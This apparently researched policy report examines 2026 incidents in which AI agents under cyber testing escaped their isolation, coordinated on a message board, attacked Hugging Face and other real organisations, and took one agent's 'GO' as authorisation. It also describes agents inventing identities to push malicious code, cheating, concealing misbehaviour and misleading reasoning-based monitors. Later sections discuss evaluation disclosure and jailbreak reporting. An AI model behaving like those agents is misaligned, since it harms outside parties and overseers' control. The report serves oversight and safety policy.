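The attack on Hugging Face began in ExploitGym, a test in which models try to break into software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI had designed the test environment to keep its agents off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got online by exploiting previously unknown flaws, shared what they learned on an improvised message board, and broke into Hugging Face to look for solutions. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that METR counted about 700 agents taking part over six days. The agents also used four accounts on four other services, as OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July, but none of this improved their scores.

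Some agents recognised that they lacked permission. One reasoned that its instructions did not extend to Hugging Face and paused. When another agent posted "GO" on the message board, the first agent took this as authorisation and went ahead, although the second had no authority to give it. Others refused to take part.

OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet. In early July, the company handled what it thought was an ordinary security problem and restarted the tests, because the staff in charge did not know about the message board. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the attack. OpenAI later found that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but no such monitoring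 covered this test.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. All three happened in or through test environments provided by Irregular. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but Claude could reach the internet because of what Anthropic called a misunderstanding between the two companies.

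In the most serious incident, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 got into a database containing several hundred rows of real data and continued after recognising that the system was real. In the second, Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 real systems installed. In the third, an internal research model broke into a company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

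Spot checks can easily miss such events. If 6 runs in 141,006 contain an incident, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 4 per cent chance of including one. Even Anthropic's large search overlooked some transcripts, and in August the company found an incident from January 2026 among them. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to model failures, because Claude seemed to believe that the targets were simulated. It later concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief and that they had acted recklessly. When Anthropic reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the environment was real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The misunderstanding with Irregular therefore explains how the models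 got online, but only part of what they did there.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how an agent under test invented identities to persuade the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. AISI had deliberately given agents internet access to measure what models could do with a human attacker's resources. Mythos 5 took unauthorised action in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. In some runs a faulty prompt had led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the rules, but agents also broke the rules when they had what they needed to solve it.

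| Test | Internet access | Who first noticed the harm to outsiders | Notice to those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ExploitGym runs | Blocked, but agents got around the block | Hugging Face, which disclosed the break-in on July 16 | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face after making the connection on July 20 |
| Anthropic's tests with Irregular | Open by mistake | Anthropic, in a later review | July 27, three days after Anthropic had identified all three incidents |
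| UK AISI's cyber test | Open on purpose | AISI's security team, on July 28 | AISI told GitHub, which hosted the project, before publishing its report |

### What the rules of engagement must fix

Rules of engagement are the agreed terms of a test, including its limits and what happens if something goes wrong. They were especially important in these three cases because the models were running without some or all of their usual safeguards, and testers who turn safeguards off need stronger protections around the model.

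The rules should first specify how to isolate the test. Anthropic asks every organisation testing its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to block internet access by default and check the block before each evaluation (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). Testers should also have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real test. Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of these models until the new practices were in place. OpenAI has been separating risky work more strictly, so that one compromised service does not by itself open a route to the internet. AISI now requires an active justification for giving a model internet access.

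Isolation can make a test less realistic. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* argues that some evaluations need controlled internet access because real attackers use the internet. That may be true of some scenarios, but the Astra models took over AISI's hardest simulated network without internet access.

The rules should also name permitted targets and actions. Irregular had given the models a target's name and internal addresses, but none of Anthropic's prompts limited where the models could look. Anthropic now wants limits phrased as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of as claims about the environment that may be false. AISI's simulations with GPT-6 Astra showed that clear limits help, but the behaviour of Mythos 5 is a reason not to rely on instructions alone.

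Testers need to check the task as well as the prompt. Anthropic asks them to confirm that a challenge is solvable, because agents given an impossible challenge often look for a way around it. AISI has added similar checks. The security firm Irregular plans to review fictional company names before each run, because someone may have registered a matching website since the last run.

Testers have to monitor a test while it runs and have clear conditions for stopping it. Anthropic's new monitor can block an action before it runs, end the task and alert a person. At OpenAI, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Agents can do a lot in half an hour, and OpenAI wants severe cases to eventually trigger an automatic shutdown. AISI is also introducing live monitoring.

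Hacking tests are hard to monitor because ordinary security tools flag much of what the model is supposed to do. Irregular says that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Monitors that read a model's reasoning can also be misled by it. When Anthropic tried some of its new monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, they missed it because they relied on the model's mistaken reasoning that the environment was simulated. Testers should therefore also watch network traffic, which is how AISI caught its agents.

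The rules should specify who will notify affected outsiders and how quickly. This is particularly important when a developer and an evaluator share a test, because each could assume that the other will notify them. Two of the organisations in Anthropic's first three incidents had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them, and it was still trying to reach the third when it published its report. Whoever notifies outsiders should also help with the clean-up. AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind and inform the users it had contacted.

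Finally, the rules should settle who pays for any damage. A developer and an evaluator can divide the cost by contract, but this does not take away an outsider's right to sue.

### California's case against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents, accusing it of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards and obstructed the investigation. Fifteen state attorneys general had already ordered OpenAI to preserve evidence from the attack, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*.

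OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. It said the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major AI company had found.

California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). OpenAI's own account partly supports this claim, since one of its teams had seen agents reach the internet more than a month before the break-in. In OpenAI's favour, the agents escaped through previously unknown flaws, and the staff who restarted the tests did not know everything that had happened. But a company that runs tests without its usual safeguards has good reason to make sure such warnings reach the people in charge.

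California is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant found responsible, as well as repayment of money that people and organisations lost. If a court counted 80 losses of control as one violation each, one defendant would owe $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. A court could count violations differently, but the changes that California also wants it to order would probably matter more, because they could turn voluntary testing rules into legal duties.

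## Who controls what testers may publish

Hugging Face never agreed to take part in OpenAI's test, so no testing contract stopped it from disclosing the July break-in. Invited testers, by contrast, usually have to sign a confidentiality agreement before they can see unreleased models and internal documents, and its terms largely determine what the public can learn from their work.

### OpenAI's contract terms, step by step

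In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside assessors. The definition of confidential information covers what testers learn about OpenAI's business, products and research while doing the work, as well as the testers' own work product and the terms of the agreement. Under that wording, a tester would need OpenAI's permission even to tell readers which restrictions it had accepted. The definition excludes information that is already public, that the tester already had, or that someone else was free to pass on.

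A separate clause makes the outputs of unreleased models ("Non-Public Models") confidential, along with anything a tester creates or discovers by using them. A transcript of a jailbreak, a test score and the tester's written analysis of both therefore count as OpenAI's confidential information. OpenAI has a commercial reason for this, since outputs can reveal what a coming product will do, but before a release the clause covers almost everything a tester produces.

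OpenAI's testers may use their work for research, teaching or academic publication on three conditions. The use must be non-commercial, it must not disclose confidential information without OpenAI's advance permission, and OpenAI must review the text and approve it in writing. OpenAI describes the review as a check on confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the published clauses do not limit its reasons for refusing or set a deadline for its answer.

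Releasing a model ends confidentiality for some test results but not others. Suppose a tester uses the final checkpoint and a helpful-only version in July, and OpenAI releases the model in August. The final checkpoint is now public, so the clause on unreleased models no longer makes its outputs confidential. The helpful-only version is still unreleased, so its results stay confidential, although they may be the best evidence of what the model can do without refusals.

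The excerpts differ on whether testers still need approval to publish after the launch. One requires approval before any publication, while the other exempts non-commercial research based on the publicly available version. The tester is called a "Supplier" in one and a "Researcher" in the other, so the excerpts probably come from different contracts, and some testers may have more freedom to publish than others.

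Under the more permissive excerpt, confidentiality also ends two years after OpenAI discloses the information, except for trade secrets. A tester who learned something in July 2025 could publish it in July 2027, too late to affect the release. Testers may disclose what a law or court order requires, but they must try to limit the disclosure and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings.

### Checking, redacting, approving and editing

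A developer's "review" of a report can involve four different rights. For example, an evaluator might report that a safety monitor reads only the last 50 messages, that it missed 40 of 100 attacks, and that the model is not ready for release. The right to check facts lets the developer point out that the monitor missed 38 attacks. The right to redact secrets lets the developer remove the 50-message limit from the report. The right to approve publication lets it block the report, and the right to edit conclusions lets it change "not ready" to "would benefit from further work".

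A broad right to redact can work like a right to approve. If a developer may remove any non-public information, it can remove the number of missed attacks, which is also non-public. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend a narrow right to redact. They point to limits proposed by Dario Amodei, under which a company could remove material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to someone else, but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. "Commercially sensitive" could still be read broadly, since a bad test result can drive away customers.

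| Arrangement | Check facts | Redact secrets | Approve publication | Edit conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's contract excerpts, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Unclear | Yes | Yes | No, by informal understanding |
| METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Comments on a late draft | Yes | No | No |
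| METR's team at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Unclear | Yes | No | Unclear |

OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what METR published about GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had an informal understanding that the teams were checking for confidential material, not approving its conclusions about risk. It reports that it changed no conclusions, takeaways or tone in response to their review. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

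Google and the other three companies decided which of their non-public facts METR could use in the *Frontier Risk Report*, but they had no right to approve the report. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits after reading their comments. Google accepted these terms for a study of AI agents inside the companies, so the terms don't show what Google DeepMind requires of outsiders who test a Gemini model before release.

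Apollo Research has worked under OpenAI's approval rule, and OpenAI lists Apollo's report on o1 among the work it reviewed before publication. Apollo also limits what it publishes through a practice it calls differential publishing. It chooses an audience for each project, from a few of its own staff to the general public. When Apollo does not publish something, the decision may therefore be its own.

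UK AISI's freedom to publish is the hardest to establish. OpenAI mentions its work with UK AISI and US CAISI in the same post as the contract excerpts, but gives no publication terms for either institute. UK AISI has published unwelcome results, such as GPT-6 Astra's attacks on simulated outside targets, but that doesn't show whether OpenAI saw or cut the text first.

### From silence to a detailed report

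Charnock and colleagues distinguish four levels of public disclosure: no information, a statement that an assessment took place, a summary report and a detailed report.

An undisclosed assessment is hard to document. If a company had used METR's "silent exit" to leave the *Frontier Risk Report*, the result would have been an undisclosed assessment, since readers would not have known that the company took part. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* contains a possible trace of another. It names xAI among the companies that have given METR access and free use of models, but its list of METR's model evaluations includes no xAI model. This does not prove that METR holds an unpublished evaluation, because METR also uses such access for research and engineering.

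In early December 2026, OpenAI's four embedded pilots were at the second level because the public knew roughly what each would study but had seen no findings. Charnock and colleagues warn that announcing an assessment without its findings can create a false sense of security if people take a company's participation as evidence that its practices are sound.

Two recent examples of the third level are METR's summaries of its pre-release evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, both listed in METR's *Updates*. The summary for GPT-5.6 Sol describes what access METR had, its main results and how uncertain they were. Irregular's report on GPT-6 Astra is between a summary and a detailed report. It gives scores for each level of difficulty, but describes the new software flaws only in general terms because some may still be present in products people use.

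Charnock and colleagues cite METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face attack as an example of the fourth level. The investigation's report explains its methods, evidence and limits, and whether the redactions mattered. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators inside a company to publish at this level at least every quarter. Detailed reports take longer to prepare and risk exposing more secrets, which could make companies less willing to volunteer.

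One way to reassure companies is an exit clause under which the developer could block the findings, but the purpose and dates of the assessment would still be published. Readers would then know that a company had withheld something, which would be better for them than METR's silent exit. Charnock and colleagues nevertheless want guarantees that developers cannot block findings at all.

### Two accounts of gpt-oss

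A developer's summary and an evaluator's own report can both be accurate yet give readers different impressions. For example, METR, one of the outside reviewers of OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss, made 17 recommendations and classed six of them as highly urgent (METR, 2025). According to its model card, OpenAI adopted nine of the 17.

| Type of recommendation | METR's total | Implemented, by METR's count |
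|---|---|---|
| Better ways to draw out dangerous abilities | 7 | 5 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |
| All | 17 | 8 |

OpenAI's total is nine and METR's is eight. A likely reason is that OpenAI counted as adopted a recommendation that METR classed as only partly addressed, which was to publish clear criteria for when a model reaches the "High" level of danger.

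OpenAI's o3 model, which was close to the "High" level, had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests. The exception was ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory procedures, so a model's result on that test could be especially important to its rating. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" but did not share them. Outsiders could therefore see the scores for gpt-oss but could not check them against OpenAI's thresholds.

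METR's report also shows that its task was narrow. OpenAI asked only for recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not judge whether OpenAI should release the weights, or consider a better-funded actor, such as a biology company that retrains the model heavily and then publishes the result. The adoption of nine of the 17 recommendations therefore doesn't measure the safety of the release, because METR assessed only part of the method behind it.

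A developer's wording can also understate how much a problem matters. According to R&D World, OpenAI acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results" in its system card for GPT-5.6. The word "instances" does not convey how badly the cheating disrupted METR's estimate of the length of task the model could complete half the time. METR says in its summary that even when it excluded the attempts that involved cheating, its estimate was 71 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

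Evaluators can correct a developer's public claims when they are free to publish how those claims compare with private information. METR did this with Anthropic's public statement that AI had sped up the company's research by less than a factor of two. Using figures from the private version of the report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

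### The STREAM reporting standard

Better reporting rules would make such differences easier to spot. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for how developers report tests of chemical and biological abilities. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies, and provide model answers and a three-page template. STREAM covers six subjects:

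- **Threat:** which danger the test is relevant to, and which results would establish or rule out the ability.
- **Test design:** how many questions there were, and who or what graded the answers.
- **Model set-up:** which version the testers used, which safeguards were on, and how they tried to get the best performance from it.
- **Results:** typical scores, their uncertainty and the number of runs.
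- **Comparison:** how people performed, or why a human baseline was not feasible.
- **Interpretation:** what the developer concludes, what would prove it wrong, how long it had to consider the results before release, and any notable disagreement about them.

STREAM measures the quality of the report, so a developer could score well by fully describing a poor test. The first version covers only benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, and was not designed for open-ended red teaming. According to the paper, extending it to cybersecurity and AI self-improvement would be fairly easy.

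McCaslin and colleagues conclude that model reports often leave out basic details of method, and that some developers substantially alter published benchmarks without clearly explaining how. One of their examples is OpenAI's report on o3, which used a version of ProtocolQA that OpenAI had changed from multiple choice to open-ended questions to make it harder and more realistic. The change may well have improved the test, but readers could no longer compare the score directly with results on the original.

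STREAM illustrates its grading with a stylised report. Judged against the same list, OpenAI's treatment of gpt-oss would lose marks on at least two points. METR found that, as of October 2025, OpenAI had not published clear criteria for the "High" level, so readers did not know which results would establish or rule out the danger. OpenAI also kept its pre-registered thresholds private, although STREAM asks developers to publish the conditions that would overturn their conclusion.

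STREAM allows developers to withhold details that could help someone cause harm. The developer would give the withheld details to an independent body, such as a government institute, and print that body's statement in the report. The same approach could work for commercial secrets. In 2025 Anthropic let METR read the material removed from Anthropic's public report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR (2025) judged the redactions justified on balance and accurately marked.

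### Whether approval makes a report worthless

Readers might dismiss reports that need a developer's approval because they see only what the company allowed. Evaluators may also soften a draft in advance because they expect objections. METR has responded by stating how redactions affected its work. It said that, except where noted, no company had removed anything important to the conclusions of the *Frontier Risk Report*.

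METR's published reports are good evidence that a report can have value even when the developer must approve it. OpenAI had to approve METR's summary on GPT-5.6 Sol, in which METR still reported that the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour. OpenAI also had to approve the gpt-oss review, and it asked METR to remove a comparison between the published paper and a confidential draft. The comparison concerned OpenAI's response to the recommendation about thresholds. METR removed it but disclosed the change and its subject, and kept its criticism that OpenAI had published no clear criteria.

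METR has also published criticism of Anthropic. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 argument that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but partly because of evidence that appeared later. It wrote that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate and that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR published both its original review and an updated one, and listed the differences in an appendix so readers could see what had changed after Anthropic responded.

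The statements about redactions also vary from case to case, which makes them more credible than a standard disclaimer. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses Anthropic's heavy redactions and includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that they are mostly relying on METR's judgement, and can give the report's conclusions less weight than if they had seen the evidence.

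METR itself decides which redactions are important enough to mention. It acknowledges that companies removed "a number of interesting pieces of color" from the *Frontier Risk Report* without a note in the text. Those details might have changed a reader's view even if they did not change METR's.

Evaluators can truthfully state in every published report that redactions did not affect their conclusions, and the public record can still be misleading if developers block other reports. Suppose evaluators complete 100 assessments, 20 of them unfavourable, and developers block half of the unfavourable ones. The public sees 90 reports, of which 10, or about 11 per cent, are unfavourable, compared with 20 per cent of all the assessments completed.

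Evaluators can avoid needing a developer's approval by testing models after release. Of the 15 model evaluations METR lists, the three with no company involvement all covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. But testing after release is too late to find problems before launch. For pre-release work, evaluators could announce each assessment when it begins. A developer could still block the report, but the public would know that one was missing.

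## Publishing results without helping attackers

Even testers who are free to publish everything leave out some details, because a detail that explains a danger can also help someone cause it. They can judge each detail by its uplift, meaning what it lets a reader do that they could not do before. A fact already in standard textbooks gives no uplift, even if it looks alarming.

### What an attacker gains

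Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask whether an attacker would have got the knowledge anyway, and whether they could understand and use it. The people who gain most from a publication are skilled enough to apply it but not to discover it themselves, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". This group is very large for a universal jailbreak, which takes skill to find but none to use. A general description of a software flaw helps far fewer people, because readers would still have to find the flaw and build an attack.

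| Content of a report | What an attacker gains | Usual treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Headline score | Very little, though it may show which model is most worth misusing | Publish |
| Test method | Little from an outline; more from the exact steps that brought out a dangerous ability | Publish the outline |
| Test questions | Possibly a lot, if the questions contain hazardous facts | Publish a harmless example |
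| Working jailbreak | A lot, even without skill, until the developer fixes it | Send it to the developer first |
| Harmful model output | A lot, if it is correct and hard to find elsewhere | Show it only to experts who must judge it |
| Unpatched software flaw | A lot for skilled attackers, and for many others if working attack code comes with it | Send it to the software's maintainers first |

Keeping questions and prompts private avoids helping attackers and stops the material from leaking into training data. For both reasons, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) proposes publishing aggregate results and giving the detailed evidence only to affected organisations and authorised reviewers. In the AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian AI Safety Institute suggests that evaluators describe how they built and checked a set of hazardous questions,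 and perhaps publish synthetic examples.

Test methods are harder to classify. Readers need them to interpret a low score, but a full account of how testers raised a model's score could help someone else raise it too. Experts consulted for the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) disagreed, with many favouring full publication. The Forum settled on sharing such methods with trusted experts and suggested that the public might learn how many hours the testers spent.

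### The case for withholding

Withholding a detail makes sense if three things are true:

1. The detail would help attackers.
2. The people who must act on it can get it privately.
3. The loss of public scrutiny does less harm than the attacks would.

The main objection to withholding results is that attackers may already have the knowledge or soon find it. In 2019, OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, and two master's students at Brown University replicated the model to show that partial publication was futile. Researchers also argue that if they don't publish a result, someone else will. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should set that argument aside and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, since otherwise everyone could use the same excuse. This works well when the other publisher is another researcher, but it doesn't address attackers who make the discovery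 themselves. Independent discovery is likely for a simple jailbreak that thousands of users might try, and much less likely for a result that required an unreleased model.

Private disclosure can fail even when everyone involved wants to fix the problem, because too many people need to act or nobody knows who they are. Anthropic's partners in testing software with Claude Mythos Preview originally worked under confidentiality agreements, which the partners had requested, according to Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens*. Lawmakers worried that these restrictions would hinder defenders outside the group. Anthropic then loosened the rules, and Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* reports that partners may now share findings with other companies' security teams, government agencies, software maintainers, journalists and the public.

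Critics of the third premise point out that secrecy can protect the developer as well as the public. *Cartel or Not?*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, complains that Anthropic withheld Mythos, evaluated its own evidence and controlled the disclosures, so outsiders could not check its claims. McCaslin and colleagues cite a precedent from the drug industry, where Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years while patients took it. Secrecy can also slow repair, because researchers who can't see a jailbreak can't replicate it, test whether a patch works or design a defence against the whole family of attacks.

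The Frontier Model Forum says reports should not draw "undue attention to especially vulnerable models", and that evaluators should withhold the name of any model with an exploitable weakness that could significantly increase biological risk. Elsewhere in the same document, it says they should name models that are already publicly available, so that outside experts can help. Withholding a name would make attacks harder, but it would also keep customers from learning which product is unsafe. That could benefit the Forum's members, who sell these products.

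The case for publishing is strongest for scores, test conditions and failures to fix a problem, which give the public grounds for criticism and give attackers little. It is much weaker for the exact wording of a jailbreak or the text of a dangerous answer. Public safety is therefore a weak reason for a developer to withhold a poor score. Some experts told the Forum that developers should also disclose more when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because outsiders need the evidence to check the claim, and that evidence should contain less that attackers could misuse.

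### How repair changes the answer

Once a developer has fixed a jailbreak and someone has confirmed the fix, publishing the jailbreak gives attackers little and lets other researchers learn from it. For example, Anthropic patched its filters against a trick that had got past an early version, then described the trick in general terms. The Frontier Model Forum would allow wider sharing of a specific vulnerability after a patch or after a preset time, such as 12 months.

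A patch by one developer does not make a jailbreak safe to publish if it also works on rival models. Majumdar and colleagues propose a coordination centre that would send each report to everyone affected. Developers and agencies would subscribe to tags for the models or risks that concern them, so Meta could subscribe to reports about its Llama models. But old copies of an open-weight model will stay vulnerable whatever its developer does, so researchers who wait for every version to be safe might never publish.

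Some knowledge helps attackers in ways that no patch can fix. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast software, which companies can often repair within weeks and update over the internet, with viruses for which nobody can make a vaccine. They also mention a weakness in master-key locks, published in 2003, that building owners could fully remove only by replacing the system. A developer can train a model to refuse a dangerous question, but if testers publish the answer, attackers can still use that answer after the model is gone.

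The numbers in the following comparison are invented. Suppose a tester finds a jailbreak, and every attack that uses it does the same harm. If the tester reports it privately, one attacker a day still finds it independently, and the developer takes 30 days to fix it. If the tester publishes it at once, 40 attackers a day use it, but public pressure leads the developer to fix it in 5 days. The other rows change one or two of these assumptions.

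| Invented case | Attacks after a private report | Attacks after immediate publication |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to find; developer responds | 1 × 30 = 30 | 40 × 5 = 200 |
| Hard to find; developer ignores private reports for a year | 1 × 365 = 365 | 40 × 5 = 200 |
| Easy to find; 30 attackers a day already use it | 30 × 30 = 900 | 40 × 5 = 200 |
| No fix exists; one year counted | 1 × 365 = 365 | 40 × 365 = 14,600 |

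With these numbers, a private report does less harm as long as the developer fixes the problem within 200 days. Disclosure deadlines rest on this reasoning. The tester keeps quiet at first, but the developer knows that the tester will eventually publish. The example leaves out the value of public scrutiny and assumes that publicity speeds up repair. It also treats all attacks as equally harmful, so it is a poor guide to biological risks, where a single attack could outweigh thousands of lesser ones.

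### What testers withheld in 2026

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods or the exact timing of their discoveries. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. Three days earlier, the National Security Agency had referred to the discoveries in an announcement calling for faster migration to newer standards.

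The companies did tell the public to replace the affected methods with NIST's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics, because the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own migration forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. They also said there was no immediate threat to the public, and that they were strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop such attacks.

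The case for withholding is strong here because replacing cryptography takes far longer than patching a program, and organisations can begin without knowing how the attack works. But those that can't replace everything at once would benefit from knowing which systems to replace first, and outsiders can't check the assurance that the threat is not immediate. Partial disclosure also did more visible harm. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that a week of conflicting warnings had unsettled markets.

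Attackers can learn from even a short announcement that there are weaknesses to find and that AI can help find them. Two companies did so separately, which suggests that a third could too. Anthropic and OpenAI cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Her argument is a good reason to keep looking for weaknesses and to warn defenders early, but it doesn't follow that researchers should publish their methods.

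Deciding what to publish is easier for software flaws because maintainers can fix them. When GPT-6 Astra used two previously unknown flaws during a test, OpenAI announced the discovery and said it was disclosing both to the maintainers. In separate tests, Astra broke into a widely used browser and an operating system. OpenAI had the model write vulnerability reports and patches, sent the findings to the maintainers, and withheld the product names and the details of how the attacks worked. It did publish how long the attacks took, since the public can learn a good deal about the model's ability from these times and attackers can do almost nothing with them. The browser attack first worked after 29 hours, on a version that lacked some protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt it to the official release.

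Irregular gave slightly more detail about its own findings. It wrote, for example, that Astra had found a flaw in a widely deployed open-source database system, and that the flaw affected the latest release available during testing. Irregular didn't name the system, so database administrators can't tell whether theirs is at risk. But until a patch exists, naming it would show attackers where to look, and most administrators could do little with the information.

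Biology evaluators mostly report scores. On 322 virology questions from SecureBio, Astra scored about 56 per cent, compared with an average of 22 per cent for human experts. On one of SecureBio's more sensitive tests, Astra gave the first answer SecureBio had seen receive full marks. OpenAI reports this result and expert reviewers' doubts about whether the answer would work in practice, but does not publish the answer. OpenAI also checked its safeguards against three detailed scenarios, each with a different pathogen and attacker, and shared the scenarios only with selected outside experts.

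The public account of UK AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 took a similar form. It gives readers enough information to criticise OpenAI for the missing retest, but leaves out the jailbreak itself.

### Coordinated disclosure and other middle routes

Most of these choices fall between full publication and silence, and evaluators can combine several routes for one finding.

| Route | Who gets the details, and when | Best suited to | Main weakness |
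|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated disclosure | The maintainer first; the public after a fix or a deadline | A flaw that one organisation can repair | The deadline may pass before the repair |
| Embargo | Several affected organisations first; everyone else on an agreed date | One flaw that affects many products | A single leak can defeat it |
| Tiered report | The public gets results, trusted experts get methods, and the developer gets the exact weakness | Tests of dangerous abilities | Readers must trust whoever sorts the material |
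| Sharing among developers | Participating companies, in confidence | Jailbreaks that carry over to rival models | Other developers and the public may hear nothing |
| Classified briefing | Officials with security clearance | Threats involving state secrets | Outsiders cannot check the claims |

In coordinated disclosure, researchers have typically given an affected company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. From January 2027, Anthropic will shorten this period for flaws its models find in other people's software. *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a target of sharing details after 30 days for the most serious flaws and 45 days for the rest, or when a patch comes out if that is sooner. If attackers are already using a flaw, the target is 7 days. Maintainers who are making progress may get an extension, and Anthropic generally waits another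 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details, so that users have time to install it.

A shorter disclosure deadline makes sense if attackers can use AI to find the same flaws, but maintainers may not be able to keep up. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of those flaws, or about 12 per cent. Some of the reports were only days old, so the final share will be higher. But many maintainers are already behind, and publishing unpatched flaws on schedule could expose their users. Anthropic says it will try to agree on a manageable pace with a project's maintainers before sending them many reports.

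The deadline is also much shorter than the 12 months that the Forum, which includes Anthropic, gives as an example for weaknesses in AI models. Some difference is reasonable, because models are harder to repair than ordinary software and the Forum was writing about biological risks. Even so, a developer that gives volunteers 30 days should be able to explain why it needs a year for its own product.

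For each finding it keeps secret, Anthropic also publishes a hash, a string of characters computed from the details. Working out the flaw from the hash is impractical, but once Anthropic releases the details, anyone can recompute the hash and check whether it matches the published one. This makes it hard to change a finding afterwards without anyone noticing. Until the details are released, readers can't tell from the hash whether the flaw is real or serious. Evaluators could use the same method for jailbreaks they have to withhold.

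Developers can warn one another through the Frontier Model Forum, whose members agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous abilities. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists six companies in the pilot: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They may use the information they receive only for safety and security, such as to improve safeguards or design evaluations. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks under legal protections covering intellectual property and antitrust, but gives no figures.

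This is probably the best existing way to report a jailbreak that works on several companies' models, though it leaves out developers such as xAI and DeepSeek. The Forum plans to include other frontier companies and explore sharing with governments. It also warns that companies will share less if doing so exposes them to penalties or triggers a duty to report to a regulator. That concern is realistic, but without a duty to report, all six companies could know about a serious weakness before any regulator did.

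Developers can also brief governments voluntarily, as Anthropic and OpenAI did about the cryptographic weaknesses, though they have not said whether any of those discussions were classified. Officials can then warn the operators of critical systems without publishing the details. But a government may want to use a weakness against its adversaries, which gives it a reason to keep the weakness secret for longer than defenders would like.

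Governments face the same problem when they share information with each other. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, argues that the British and American institutes should share some kinds of information with the international network of institutes, withhold others and decide the rest case by case. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from February 2026, reports that the network's ten members agree evaluations should be transparent and in principle repeatable, but that what evaluators should share "remains an open question".

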